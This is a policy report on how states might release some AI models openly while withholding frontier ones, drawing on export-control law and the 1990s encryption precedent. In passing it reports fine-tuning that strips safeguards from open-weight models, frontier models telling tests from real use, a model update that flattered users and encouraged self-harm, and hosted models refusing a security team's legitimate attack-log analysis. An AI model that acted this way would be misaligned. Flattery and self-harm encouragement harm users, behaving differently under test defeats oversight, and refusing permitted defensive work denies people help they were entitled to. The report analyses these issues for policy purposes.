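# Two-track national AI strategies: releasing widely available models while withholding the most capable ones

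## What a state can release and what it can withhold

A two-track AI strategy is a national policy of spreading some AI models as widely as possible while restricting access to others, usually the most capable. China publicly pursued both aims in 2026. In July, President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to “encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing” (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). Three months later, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models with two trillion parameters or more (Chan, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

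Releasing and withholding AI conflict less than they seem to, because a state can release AI in several ways. It can let foreigners use a model without giving them a copy. It can give away a small model and keep a large one, or let a company publish a model and still refuse to sell the kind of chips used to train it. Which of these combinations will work depends on what a model is made of and how it reaches its users.

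### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them until the system can predict text well, as Scientific American explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The weights hold most of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model.

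American developers generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and offer hosted access, which lets people use a model through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) that connects it to other software, without receiving the weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so anyone can run it outside the developer's app or API. There is a range of intermediate arrangements between hosted access and open weights.

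A developer can sell access to a model and also publish its weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 as a paid service in July 2026 and announced that it would publish the weights within days. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that Moonshot could keep selling access even after other companies began hosting K3.

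Hardware limits how useful a downloaded model is. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, and a computer needs many specialised chips working together to hold them in fast memory and answer at a useful speed. Three days after the launch, Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Kyle Chan argued that publishing the weights gets around this shortage because outside providers can then serve the model on machines they have already paid for. The direct beneficiaries of a very large open-weight release are therefore cloud companies, universities and governments with servers, through which most other people use the model.

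### Why a developer cannot take back published weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can make such a model harder to get by taking down the download page, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them.

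Releasing a model's weights also ends supervision of its use. The operator of an API can check who its customers are, look for misuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this for people running downloaded weights. The filters that screen questions and answers are separate programs, so a user who runs the model can leave them out. Refusals trained into the model are somewhat harder to remove, but users can do it by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They judge that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make the job laborious.

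One partial defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In some experiments, filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological weapons risks, but it was ineffective in a test on gpt-oss. Filtering is harder where useful and harmful skills overlap, as in computer security, where finding a flaw in a program is a step towards both repairing and attacking it.

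A government therefore has to apply any control on publication before release, because nothing it does afterwards can affect the copies already made. It also can't keep a published model within its own borders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international scientific exchange, treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders as soon as the weights are released.

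Permanence is also much of what attracts recipients. A foreign ministry or hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines need not worry that the supplier will cut it off. That worry had some basis in 2026. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the American developer Anthropic cut international access to its newest model, Fable 5, and the Chinese company Z.ai released a large open-weight model one day later.

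### “Open source” and “open weight”

People often call downloadable models open source, but many are only open-weight, a distinction that James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, stressed to Scientific American. An open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made, though researchers and standards bodies still disagree about how much of the training process that includes. Developers of an open-weight model may not disclose its training data or history. Few models are fully open, and the best-known Chinese releases are open-weight.

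Chinese official language does not separate the two. In Shanghai, Xi used the four-character slogan *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放), "open source and openness". According to The Strategist, the slogan dates from 2017 and covers the sharing of almost any AI resource. State media have applied it to cloud computing, data sets and, in March 2026, chip architecture. A call for *kaiyuan kaifang* therefore does not commit the government to releasing any particular model. China could publish research, tools and mid-sized models, keep the weights of its strongest system secret, and still be doing what Xi recommended.

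### From chips to applications

The AI value chain runs from the hardware to the products that ordinary people use, and a state's options change along the way.

Chips are physical goods, so customs officers can count them and a ministry can license each shipment. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chip designs, however, are information, so a developer can publish them or a state can try to keep them at home. China's draft export controls would restrict several chip design technologies, including designs for AI chips built in stacked layers, according to Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

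The owner of a computing cluster, the linked chips on which companies train and run models, can share it without giving it up by renting out time under a contract the owner can end. A company can also build a cluster abroad and continue to operate it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) proposes simplified licensing for this second arrangement.

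A company with a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere, can publish it, host it for everyone, host it for a few users, or use it only internally. Most of the political argument is about this choice.

An agent is a model joined to software that lets it act through a long series of steps, for example by running programs or operating websites. A developer can publish the software and keep the model on its servers. Publishing the model and withholding the software achieves less, since other programmers can write their own software. China's draft would ban the export of agents built for national defence and critical information infrastructure.

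Smaller models fit on a laptop or phone, and a state loses little by releasing them. Once several countries have published comparable models, no single state gains much by withholding its own. MOFCOM has said that lightweight versions running on a user's device fall outside its proposed controls. That exemption is reasonable, but small models can still cause harm. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues, and those generators are modest systems compared with a frontier language model.

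Applications such as chatbots, translation services and office software are at the far end. Users receive only the outputs, so a state can encourage the spread of applications abroad while the provider can still withdraw them. MOFCOM's draft would not restrict apps, websites or online software services, even if they run on a restricted model. ChinaTechNews, in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), puts the dividing line between using a Chinese model online and deploying the technology on servers overseas.

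### Measuring a model: parameters and training compute

A rule that treats strong models differently from weak ones needs a way to tell them apart, preferably before anyone has been harmed. Lawmakers have mostly chosen measures of size. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. The usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

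where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six has a simple origin. For every token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training algorithm works out how to correct it.

The word “active” matters because some models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Total parameters are all the weights in the file, and active parameters are those used to process any one token. Alibaba puts both numbers in its model names, so Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total and 22 billion active. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that Chinese developers have favoured the design because it gets more performance out of computing power, which American chip controls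 have made scarce.

Training a model of that shape on 30 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × 22 billion × 30 trillion, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A conventional model of the same total size, with all 235 billion parameters active, would need about 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the same text, more than ten times as much. A limit on training compute could easily fall between these two models, which a limit on total parameters would treat alike.

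Both measures are proxies for capability. Better training methods get more out of the same compute, and the formula leaves out much of the compute a developer may use for experiments and for generating training data. Anyone can count the parameters of a published model, but estimating its training compute requires the number of training tokens, which the developer may not disclose.

### Instruments of control and promotion

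The most formal means of withholding is the export licence, a permit to transfer listed technology abroad. A catalogue of controlled technologies may prohibit a transfer outright, require officials to examine each case, or grant a licence automatically when the exporter files. CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), which carries a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's answers about the draft revision of China's catalogue, describes automatic licensing as amounting to export on declaration.

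A state can restrict models by the user's nationality, and the restriction can cover hosted access as well as weights. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign persons from two AI models, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a commerce agency in Shenzhen. Two weeks later the agency reported that the department had withdrawn its export control order on Anthropic's models.

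In a release to vetted users, the developer keeps the weights and gives selected customers access, such as security firms that need to find flaws before attackers do. A developer can also use limited access as a trial before deciding whether to publish the model.

A state can let developers release models above a threshold on condition that they meet safety duties such as testing, documentation or reporting. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers illustrates such duties. Its signatories undertake to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Lawmakers can combine such duties with outright bans. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends a tiered approach, in which developers publish weights when they can do so safely and otherwise withhold them.

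Companies often withhold model weights to earn revenue from them, without any government involvement. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes some models but keeps its main image and video generators closed. From outside, such a commercial decision can look the same as state policy, and a government satisfied with the result has no need to issue an order.

The means of promotion are more familiar. A state can subsidize computing time or research, buy from developers of open-weight models, and use diplomacy to find users abroad. In the Shanghai speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and celebrated the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has since offered WAICO members easier technology exports. A state can also grant a legal exemption, which costs the treasury nothing. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*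 (2026), the MOFCOM notice that opened the draft for comment, excludes any technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

### Withheld from whom

Governments and companies use the same vocabulary of restriction for policies that shut out quite different people.

An export control withholds technology from foreigners but lets people at home keep using it. MOFCOM's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. MOFCOM does not count API access as such a move, so foreigners could still use a restricted model through an API, though they would no longer be able to have their own copy. Reuters reported in July 2026, in an account that AsiaOne repeats, that Chinese authorities had considered going further and had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models.

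Withholding a model from the public is a different policy, and it need not depend on nationality. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its capabilities, so people without special access could not use it, whether they were American or foreign.

A state may also reserve a system for its own use. The closest case in China's draft is models trained on sensitive national data, whose core technology nobody could export. But an export ban does not determine who may use such a model inside the country. That depends on secrecy rules and contracts, which outsiders seldom see.

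Published weights erase these distinctions, because they reach domestic companies, foreign rivals and other governments together. A state cannot let its own start-ups build freely on a strong open-weight model while denying that model to anyone else. Kimi K3 is well above the two-trillion-parameter line in MOFCOM's draft, yet the draft exempts models whose weights are already public and would grant future open releases above the line an automatic licence, as Caixin reported in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A Chinese company could face a stricter review for licensing a model of that size privately to one foreign customer than for publishing its weights.

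## The argument for open release below a line and restriction above it

Most AI models do more good than harm once they are public, but a few could help many people do severe harm. A two-track policy assumes that a government can tell the two kinds apart well enough to restrict the dangerous models and leave the rest alone.

### What a state gains from wide release

The main economic reason for release comes from the study of national power. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, mainly argues that long-run growth and national standing depend on how broadly a country adopts general-purpose technologies, as Wellisz (2024) reports in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*. Ding disagrees with a school that explains the rise of great powers by their lead in inventing things in a few key industries. If AI is a general-purpose technology, a country whose hospitals,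 factories and tax offices all use a good model will grow faster than one that owns the best model but uses it only in a few laboratories.

This is a reason to make models cheap at home. It does not by itself justify releasing them to foreign users, who may adopt them faster, so release abroad has to bring other gains.

One benefit of open release is that outsiders can improve the model for free. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) separates three kinds of progress: new uses for a model, greater safety and greater capability. It finds that openness helps most with new uses, because anyone can adapt the model and test it inside a product. Openness helps less with capability at the frontier, where few outsiders have the computing power, data and staff to contribute. A drawback, according to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*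 (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), is that developers of open models generally do not see the user feedback and logs that their closed competitors use to improve.

Open release also gives developers influence over what others build. A company that gives away a model can make it a technical standard, attract products that depend on it and undercut a competitor's paid service, as Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a mathematical study of release policy. Governments have similar motives. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) argues that technological rivalry can itself make openness attractive to a state, using China as the example.

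A state can get much of this benefit by releasing models somewhat behind the frontier, since a clinic does not need the world's strongest system to help with its paperwork. But the released models must be at least as good as those a rival gives away.

### Marginal risk

The harms that worry Seger and colleagues most come from a few abilities. Their leading examples are helping non-experts obtain biological or chemical weapons and mounting cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm from such abilities can rise steeply, because a model that lets a novice produce a dangerous pathogen gives thousands of people an ability that only trained specialists had before. By comparison, a slight improvement in a model's letter-writing makes fraud only slightly easier. In 2023 they judged that existing models had not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks. They expected some later models to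 be too dangerous to publish, “at least initially”, and thought these might become safe to release as society's defences improved.

A dangerous ability does not by itself justify withholding a model if people can already get that ability elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the misuse it makes possible beyond what closed models and older technologies such as web search already allow. In six steps, the assessor names the threat and who is likely to carry it out, establishes how much of this harm already occurs, identifies existing defences, presents evidence of what the open model adds, estimates how easily society could defend against the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete.

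They also assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. In early 2024, they found it low for the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models this way. They found it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Restricting only the most capable models would not address this risk, because small image generators can make such images.

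A marginal risk assessment holds only for a particular model at a particular time, and the finding on software flaws is now outdated. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts how Anthropic's Mythos model discovered hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in April 2026.

OpenAI made such a comparison before it published gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares the model with closed systems and with three Chinese open-weight ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Under this method, every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each add 10 percent to the existing risk, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level, although no single step looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this compounding. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026)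 reserves the strictest treatment, including an outside audit and continuous monitoring, for open releases that surpass the best closed models, since no earlier model provides a baseline for them.

Under this argument, a state should release a model as long as the benefit exceeds the marginal risk. Applying this rule takes a political judgement that the six steps of Kapoor and colleagues' framework do not supply. They say that the framework does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the harms of not releasing a model.

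### Falling costs and adaptation buffers

A withheld capability gets cheaper to reproduce every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the paper's model, cheaper chips and better algorithms let more people afford any given level of performance (the access effect) and give each developer more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover a dangerous capability first, and smaller developers reach it later.

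As an illustration, suppose that reproducing some capability costs $100 million today and that efficiency improves threefold a year. The cost after *t* years is

$100 million ÷ 3ᵗ

which comes to about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four. The result is sensitive to the rate of improvement:

| Yearly improvement | Cost after two years | Time until the cost is $1 million |
|---|---|---|
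| 2.7-fold | $13.8 million | 4.7 years |
| 3-fold | $11.1 million | 4.2 years |
| 3.9-fold | $6.6 million | 3.4 years |
| 60-fold | $28,000 | 1.1 years |

The lowest rate corresponds to an estimate, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the computation needed for a given language-model performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also attributes to better algorithms a fall of about threefold a year in the price of using open-weight models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds a hardware gain of 1.3-fold a year, and multiplying the two gives 3.9-fold. Sixtyfold is the top of the range in *The Closing Window* (2026), and extrapolating it for long would be unwise.

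Small developers may not benefit from the full decline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points to evidence that algorithmic progress has mostly favoured very large training runs, and Pilz and colleagues add that leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. But attackers need not train a model themselves. Commey lists theft, leaks, purchases through intermediaries, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and foreign releases among the other routes, and the quickest route determines how long the delay lasts. Even a small trial can leak. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, reports that members of a Discord chat group gained access to Mythos during its most restricted test. On foreign releases, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind comparable closed ones in cyber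 tests.

Two camps that take the danger seriously disagree over how the speed of diffusion should shape policy. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang advise states to build up their economies and armed forces with AI while denying catastrophically dangerous AI to terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts their account of the threat but thinks the remedy cannot last. Toner argues that a government can track the frontier because frontier training needs enormous computing clusters, but that keeping a fixed capability from everyone means policing more and more people as the cost of building it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect.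 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws the same contrast with nuclear weapons, which depend on a material that states can control.

Toner would treat the time between the first frontier model with a capability and that capability's general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which to prepare. Governments could use it to help operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. They can lengthen it by delaying open releases somewhat or by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner welcomes the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years, so the dispute with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is mostly about whether restrictions should be permanent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi,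 Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges governments to invest in adaptation, because restricting models gets harder as the number of developers grows.

Whether a delay is worth the cost depends on how long defenders need. In a second illustration, also with invented figures, a model can find flaws in the software that runs power grids, and defenders with early access need twelve months to patch them. Until they finish, public access to the model would cause $300 million of damage a month. Withholding it costs the state $100 million a month in lost adoption, plus a one-time loss of $1 billion from users who settle permanently on a foreign model.

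If attackers have to train an equivalent model themselves and can spend $10 million, they need about 2.1 years at the threefold rate. The state can therefore withhold its model for the full twelve months, which avoids $3.6 billion in damage and costs $2.2 billion. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent after four months, the delay avoids only $1.2 billion in damage and costs $1.4 billion. With these figures, the delay has to last five months to break even.

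Patching does not run to a fixed schedule, and Commey allows for that by giving both sides random completion times. The probability that selected defenders deploy their protection before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the model goes public is

P = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' yearly rate of deployment, λ the adversaries' yearly rate of obtaining a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. If defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries three months (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. An unlimited one does no better than one in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance to about 20 percent. A government in that position should spend its money on patching and not on a longer embargo.

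### Two states with the same model

So far the state has made its choice while others merely caught up. Now suppose that two states, A and B, have equally capable models and must each decide whether to publish. In this illustration, the only state to publish gains 10 units of adoption and influence, while two that publish gain 5 each. If either model is public, both states suffer 8 units of damage, and a second, equal model adds none. The first number in each cell is A's result:

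| | B withholds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A withholds | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A publishes | 2, −8 | −3, −3 |

If B publishes, A suffers the damage anyway but can recover some adoption by publishing too, so it gets −3 instead of −8. If B withholds, A still does better by publishing, with 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both publish and end at −3, although each would have got 0 if both had withheld.

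The result changes when the damage exceeds the 10 units a state gains by publishing alone. At 12 units of damage, a state that publishes alone ends up at −2, so it would rather withhold if it trusts the other to do the same. Rivals can therefore maintain a line without an enforceable agreement only for capabilities whose release would hurt the publishing state more than it would gain. With damage between 5 and 10 units, both states would be better off if both withheld, but each has an incentive to publish.

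This argument assumes that the two models are equally capable. If B's published model is weaker, A prevents the additional damage by withholding its own, and has to weigh that against the lost adoption. The models also have to be equal in the dangerous ability, since two models with the same average score on general tests may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about pathogens.

The states must also value harm similarly. If B counts the damage as only 3 units, because its networks are less exposed or its leaders care less, it will publish even when A faces 12, and A's restraint will achieve nothing. Terrorists and criminals threaten both the United States and China, which gives the two countries some reason to value the harm similarly. Members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019 discuss this possibility in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state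 actors*.

The case is different when a rival has an equally capable model but has not released it. Withholding one's own model cannot deprive the rival's government of the capability. It can still keep the capability from criminals, but it also denies it to defenders at home. In Commey's analysis of this case, publication is better only if the yearly gains in defence and other benefits, minus the added misuse, exceed the irreversible losses spread over time. A rival's secret model is therefore not enough to justify publishing a dangerous one.

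Commey finds that the faster adversaries can obtain substitutes, the better release compares with permanent control. Release may be the better policy above some speed, but if casual misuse is severe enough, control is better at any speed. Commey also compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders followed by release in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. These shares are not probabilities, because Commey had no measurements to fix the inputs, and using wider ranges raised the share for permanent control to 32.3 percent. They do show that neither openness nor control is best under all plausible assumptions.

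### Objections to drawing a line

A government needs some measurement to set the line, and the usual ones track danger poorly. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 needed in the same year. Pilz and colleagues mention it because similar tools could help design biological weapons. A compute threshold also goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency tripled every year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ within four years to cover the same capability, and by then it would cover many harmless models too.

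The usual reply to criticism of size thresholds is to use size only to choose which models to test, and to draw the line based on the results. That is better, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models can increasingly tell tests from real use. Small specialised tools need separate rules because a size threshold would exempt them from testing.

Defenders of open models reply that having more people look for flaws makes everyone safer. Seger and colleagues test this claim using factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, including whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and how easily defenders can find and spread a fix. These factors favor openness for ordinary software, since attackers often find flaws by themselves and automatic updates deliver the fix. Flaws in an AI model are harder to fix, and its developer cannot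 make people install the corrected version.

But defenders also use models to protect other systems, and the case for openness is stronger there. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face. The site's security team had more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions to analyse, and the commercial hosted models they tried first refused because the material contained real attack code. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. Commey, who recounts the incident, cautions that nobody ran a controlled comparison. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need their own copy of a capable model, but a government could arrange this for vetted organisations without publishing the weights. CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, raises the question of who counts as a defender. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software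 may never be approved. Even so, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a defence of open models, concedes that the danger of cyber abuse may make release morally doubtful above some level of capability.

Lists of approved users also concentrate power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and gated releases could strengthen a few companies and American agencies while drawing money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. Developers can also profit from restriction, as Commey observes, so their claims that a model is too dangerous to publish need independent checking.

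Seger and colleagues suggest wider access for researchers and democratic oversight of the decisions. An expiry condition would do more to limit the concentration. Commey proposes tying early access to concrete results such as tested patches and protected systems, and a government could end a restriction once defenders had achieved those results.

Open release also helps rivals. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries would need five years on average to obtain a substitute, while defenders would need eight months. After one year, publication would add about 3.7 times as much expected capability to adversaries as to defenders, because defenders would probably have obtained a substitute by then anyway.

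Pilz and colleagues' performance effect offers a partial answer. The efficiency gains that let others reproduce an old model also let the largest investors train a better one, so a state that publishes last year's capability can stay ahead as long as it keeps its newest weights secure and its investment high. The lead shrinks when further improvement stops being useful, as happened with software for reading handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. In biology even a large lead may give little protection, because a state with an excellent protein model might still be unable to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. This is a reason to set the line lower for biological capabilities than for most others.

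## Two precedents: export-grade encryption and the civilian GPS signal

In the 1990s the United States spread two technologies widely while holding back a stronger version of each. American companies could sell weak encryption software abroad with little difficulty but needed a licence to sell strong encryption. Anyone in the world could use the Global Positioning System (GPS) free of charge, but the civilian signal contained a deliberate error. By mid-2000 the government had lifted most of the encryption controls and removed the error.

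### Key length

Encryption software scrambles a message using a key, a string of ones and zeros that the recipient needs to unscramble it. If the method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. The last column below is based on a machine that tests 88.8 billion keys a second, the speed of one campaigners built in 1998.

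| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 2⁴⁰, or 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 2⁵⁶, or 72 quadrillion | 9.4 days |
| 128 bits | 2¹²⁸, or 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

The 16-bit difference in key length between the first two rows multiplies the work of trying every key by 65,536, but the software company can use a longer key with very little extra effort.

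### The 40-bit rule

American law classed encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed its own licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, used these regulations to block the export of nearly all such products, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). In July 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to move mass-market programs with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department's more lenient list. After a single review, a company could generally sell such a program abroad without further approval.

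The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists the other conditions. The program had to use one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, and users had to be unable to alter the encryption. Programs often use a second, much longer key to exchange the encryption key safely, and the rule limited that second key to 512 bits. But banks could use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and foreign branches of American companies usually obtained licences for keys longer than 40 bits.

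The committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. It concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government see and influence what companies were developing. Senior intelligence officials already accepted that they would intercept less in the long run.

### Breaking the keys in public

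Computing soon became cheap enough for amateurs to break 40-bit keys. The dates and durations below come mainly from Clayton's survey, *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, and from the National Research Council. The 56-bit entries are for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher the US government adopted in 1977.

| Date | Key | Time taken | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
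| August 1995 | 40-bit | 31.8 hours | Computers of about 200 volunteers |
| January 1996 | 40-bit | 8 days | One $83,000 graphics computer |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | 3.5 hours | About 250 workstations |
| March to June 1997 | 56-bit | About 90 days | Up to 14,000 machines in a day |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit | 39 days | Tens of thousands of machines |
| July 1998 | 56-bit | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 |

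The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built the last machine to rebut officials who claimed that cracking one DES message would take months on a multimillion-dollar network. The result was foreseeable, since the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a design in 1977 for a $20 million machine that could find a DES key every day.

These demonstrations made the exportable products hard to sell. After the 1997 break, The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* predicted that nobody would buy American software that a student could crack in an afternoon. About half of American information technology sales were abroad, so companies had good reason to press for a higher limit.

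### Foreign products and weaker security at home

By March 1996, a survey by Trusted Information Systems had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. Critics of the export controls took this as proof that the controls had failed. A National Research Council committee disagreed in part. It read the brochures and manuals of some foreign products and found elementary faults in the products, including a British program that accepted a one-character password as its key. Most customers also wanted encryption built into the software they already used, which was largely American, and few foreign companies offered that. The committee concluded that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad, although low public interest in security was probably also a cause. Major powers made their own ciphers, so the controls did nothing to stop them.

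The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where no law limited encryption. Netscape, which made a leading web browser, sold a boxed version with 128-bit keys and put a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the weaker version because downloading it was more convenient. Maintaining two versions of a program cost companies money, and many sold the weak one everywhere.

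### From 56 bits to almost no limit

The government first offered a higher export limit in exchange for a different kind of access. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they committed to building "key recovery", a way to retrieve the key to a user's messages without the user's help. In 1998 the government dropped that condition and allowed 56-bit exports after one technical review, as FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* records. EFF broke a 56-bit key the same year.

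A separate dispute concerned source code, the text of a program as programmers write it. Officials often kept source code under the stricter munitions rules even when they released the finished program from them, because programmers could easily modify source code. EFF published the complete design of its DES machine in a paper book because printed text was safer to publish and posting the design online might have been a crime.

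Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student when he sued for the right to distribute his encryption software. On 6 May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority reasoned that source code is a form of speech and held that the regulations amounted to a licensing scheme for publication, according to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999). In September the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the regulations, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The litigation ended in 2003. Bernstein had obtained much of what he wanted, but the case left no appeals ruling that would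 prevent a later government from requiring a license to publish code.

In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to private buyers, and retail products to governments too. According to USIA (2000), the US government's information agency, source code no longer needed a licence, though bans on sales to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained. (American rules of 2025 made a similar exception for published model weights.) The government had announced in September 1999 that products would still go through a technical review, which let it see what companies sold even after it stopped delaying strong encryption.

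The government was under several pressures in those months, and the record does not show which mattered most. It faced a rehearing it might lose, a small charity had broken the 56-bit encryption standard, and the industry was losing foreign sales. A bill before the U.S. Senate would also have lifted export controls on any encryption product whose strength foreign competitors could match.

### FREAK and Logjam

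Export-grade encryption caused harm long after the export rule ended. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first use a protocol called TLS to agree on an encryption method. In 2015 many servers still accepted the old 512-bit export mode because their operators had never switched it off.

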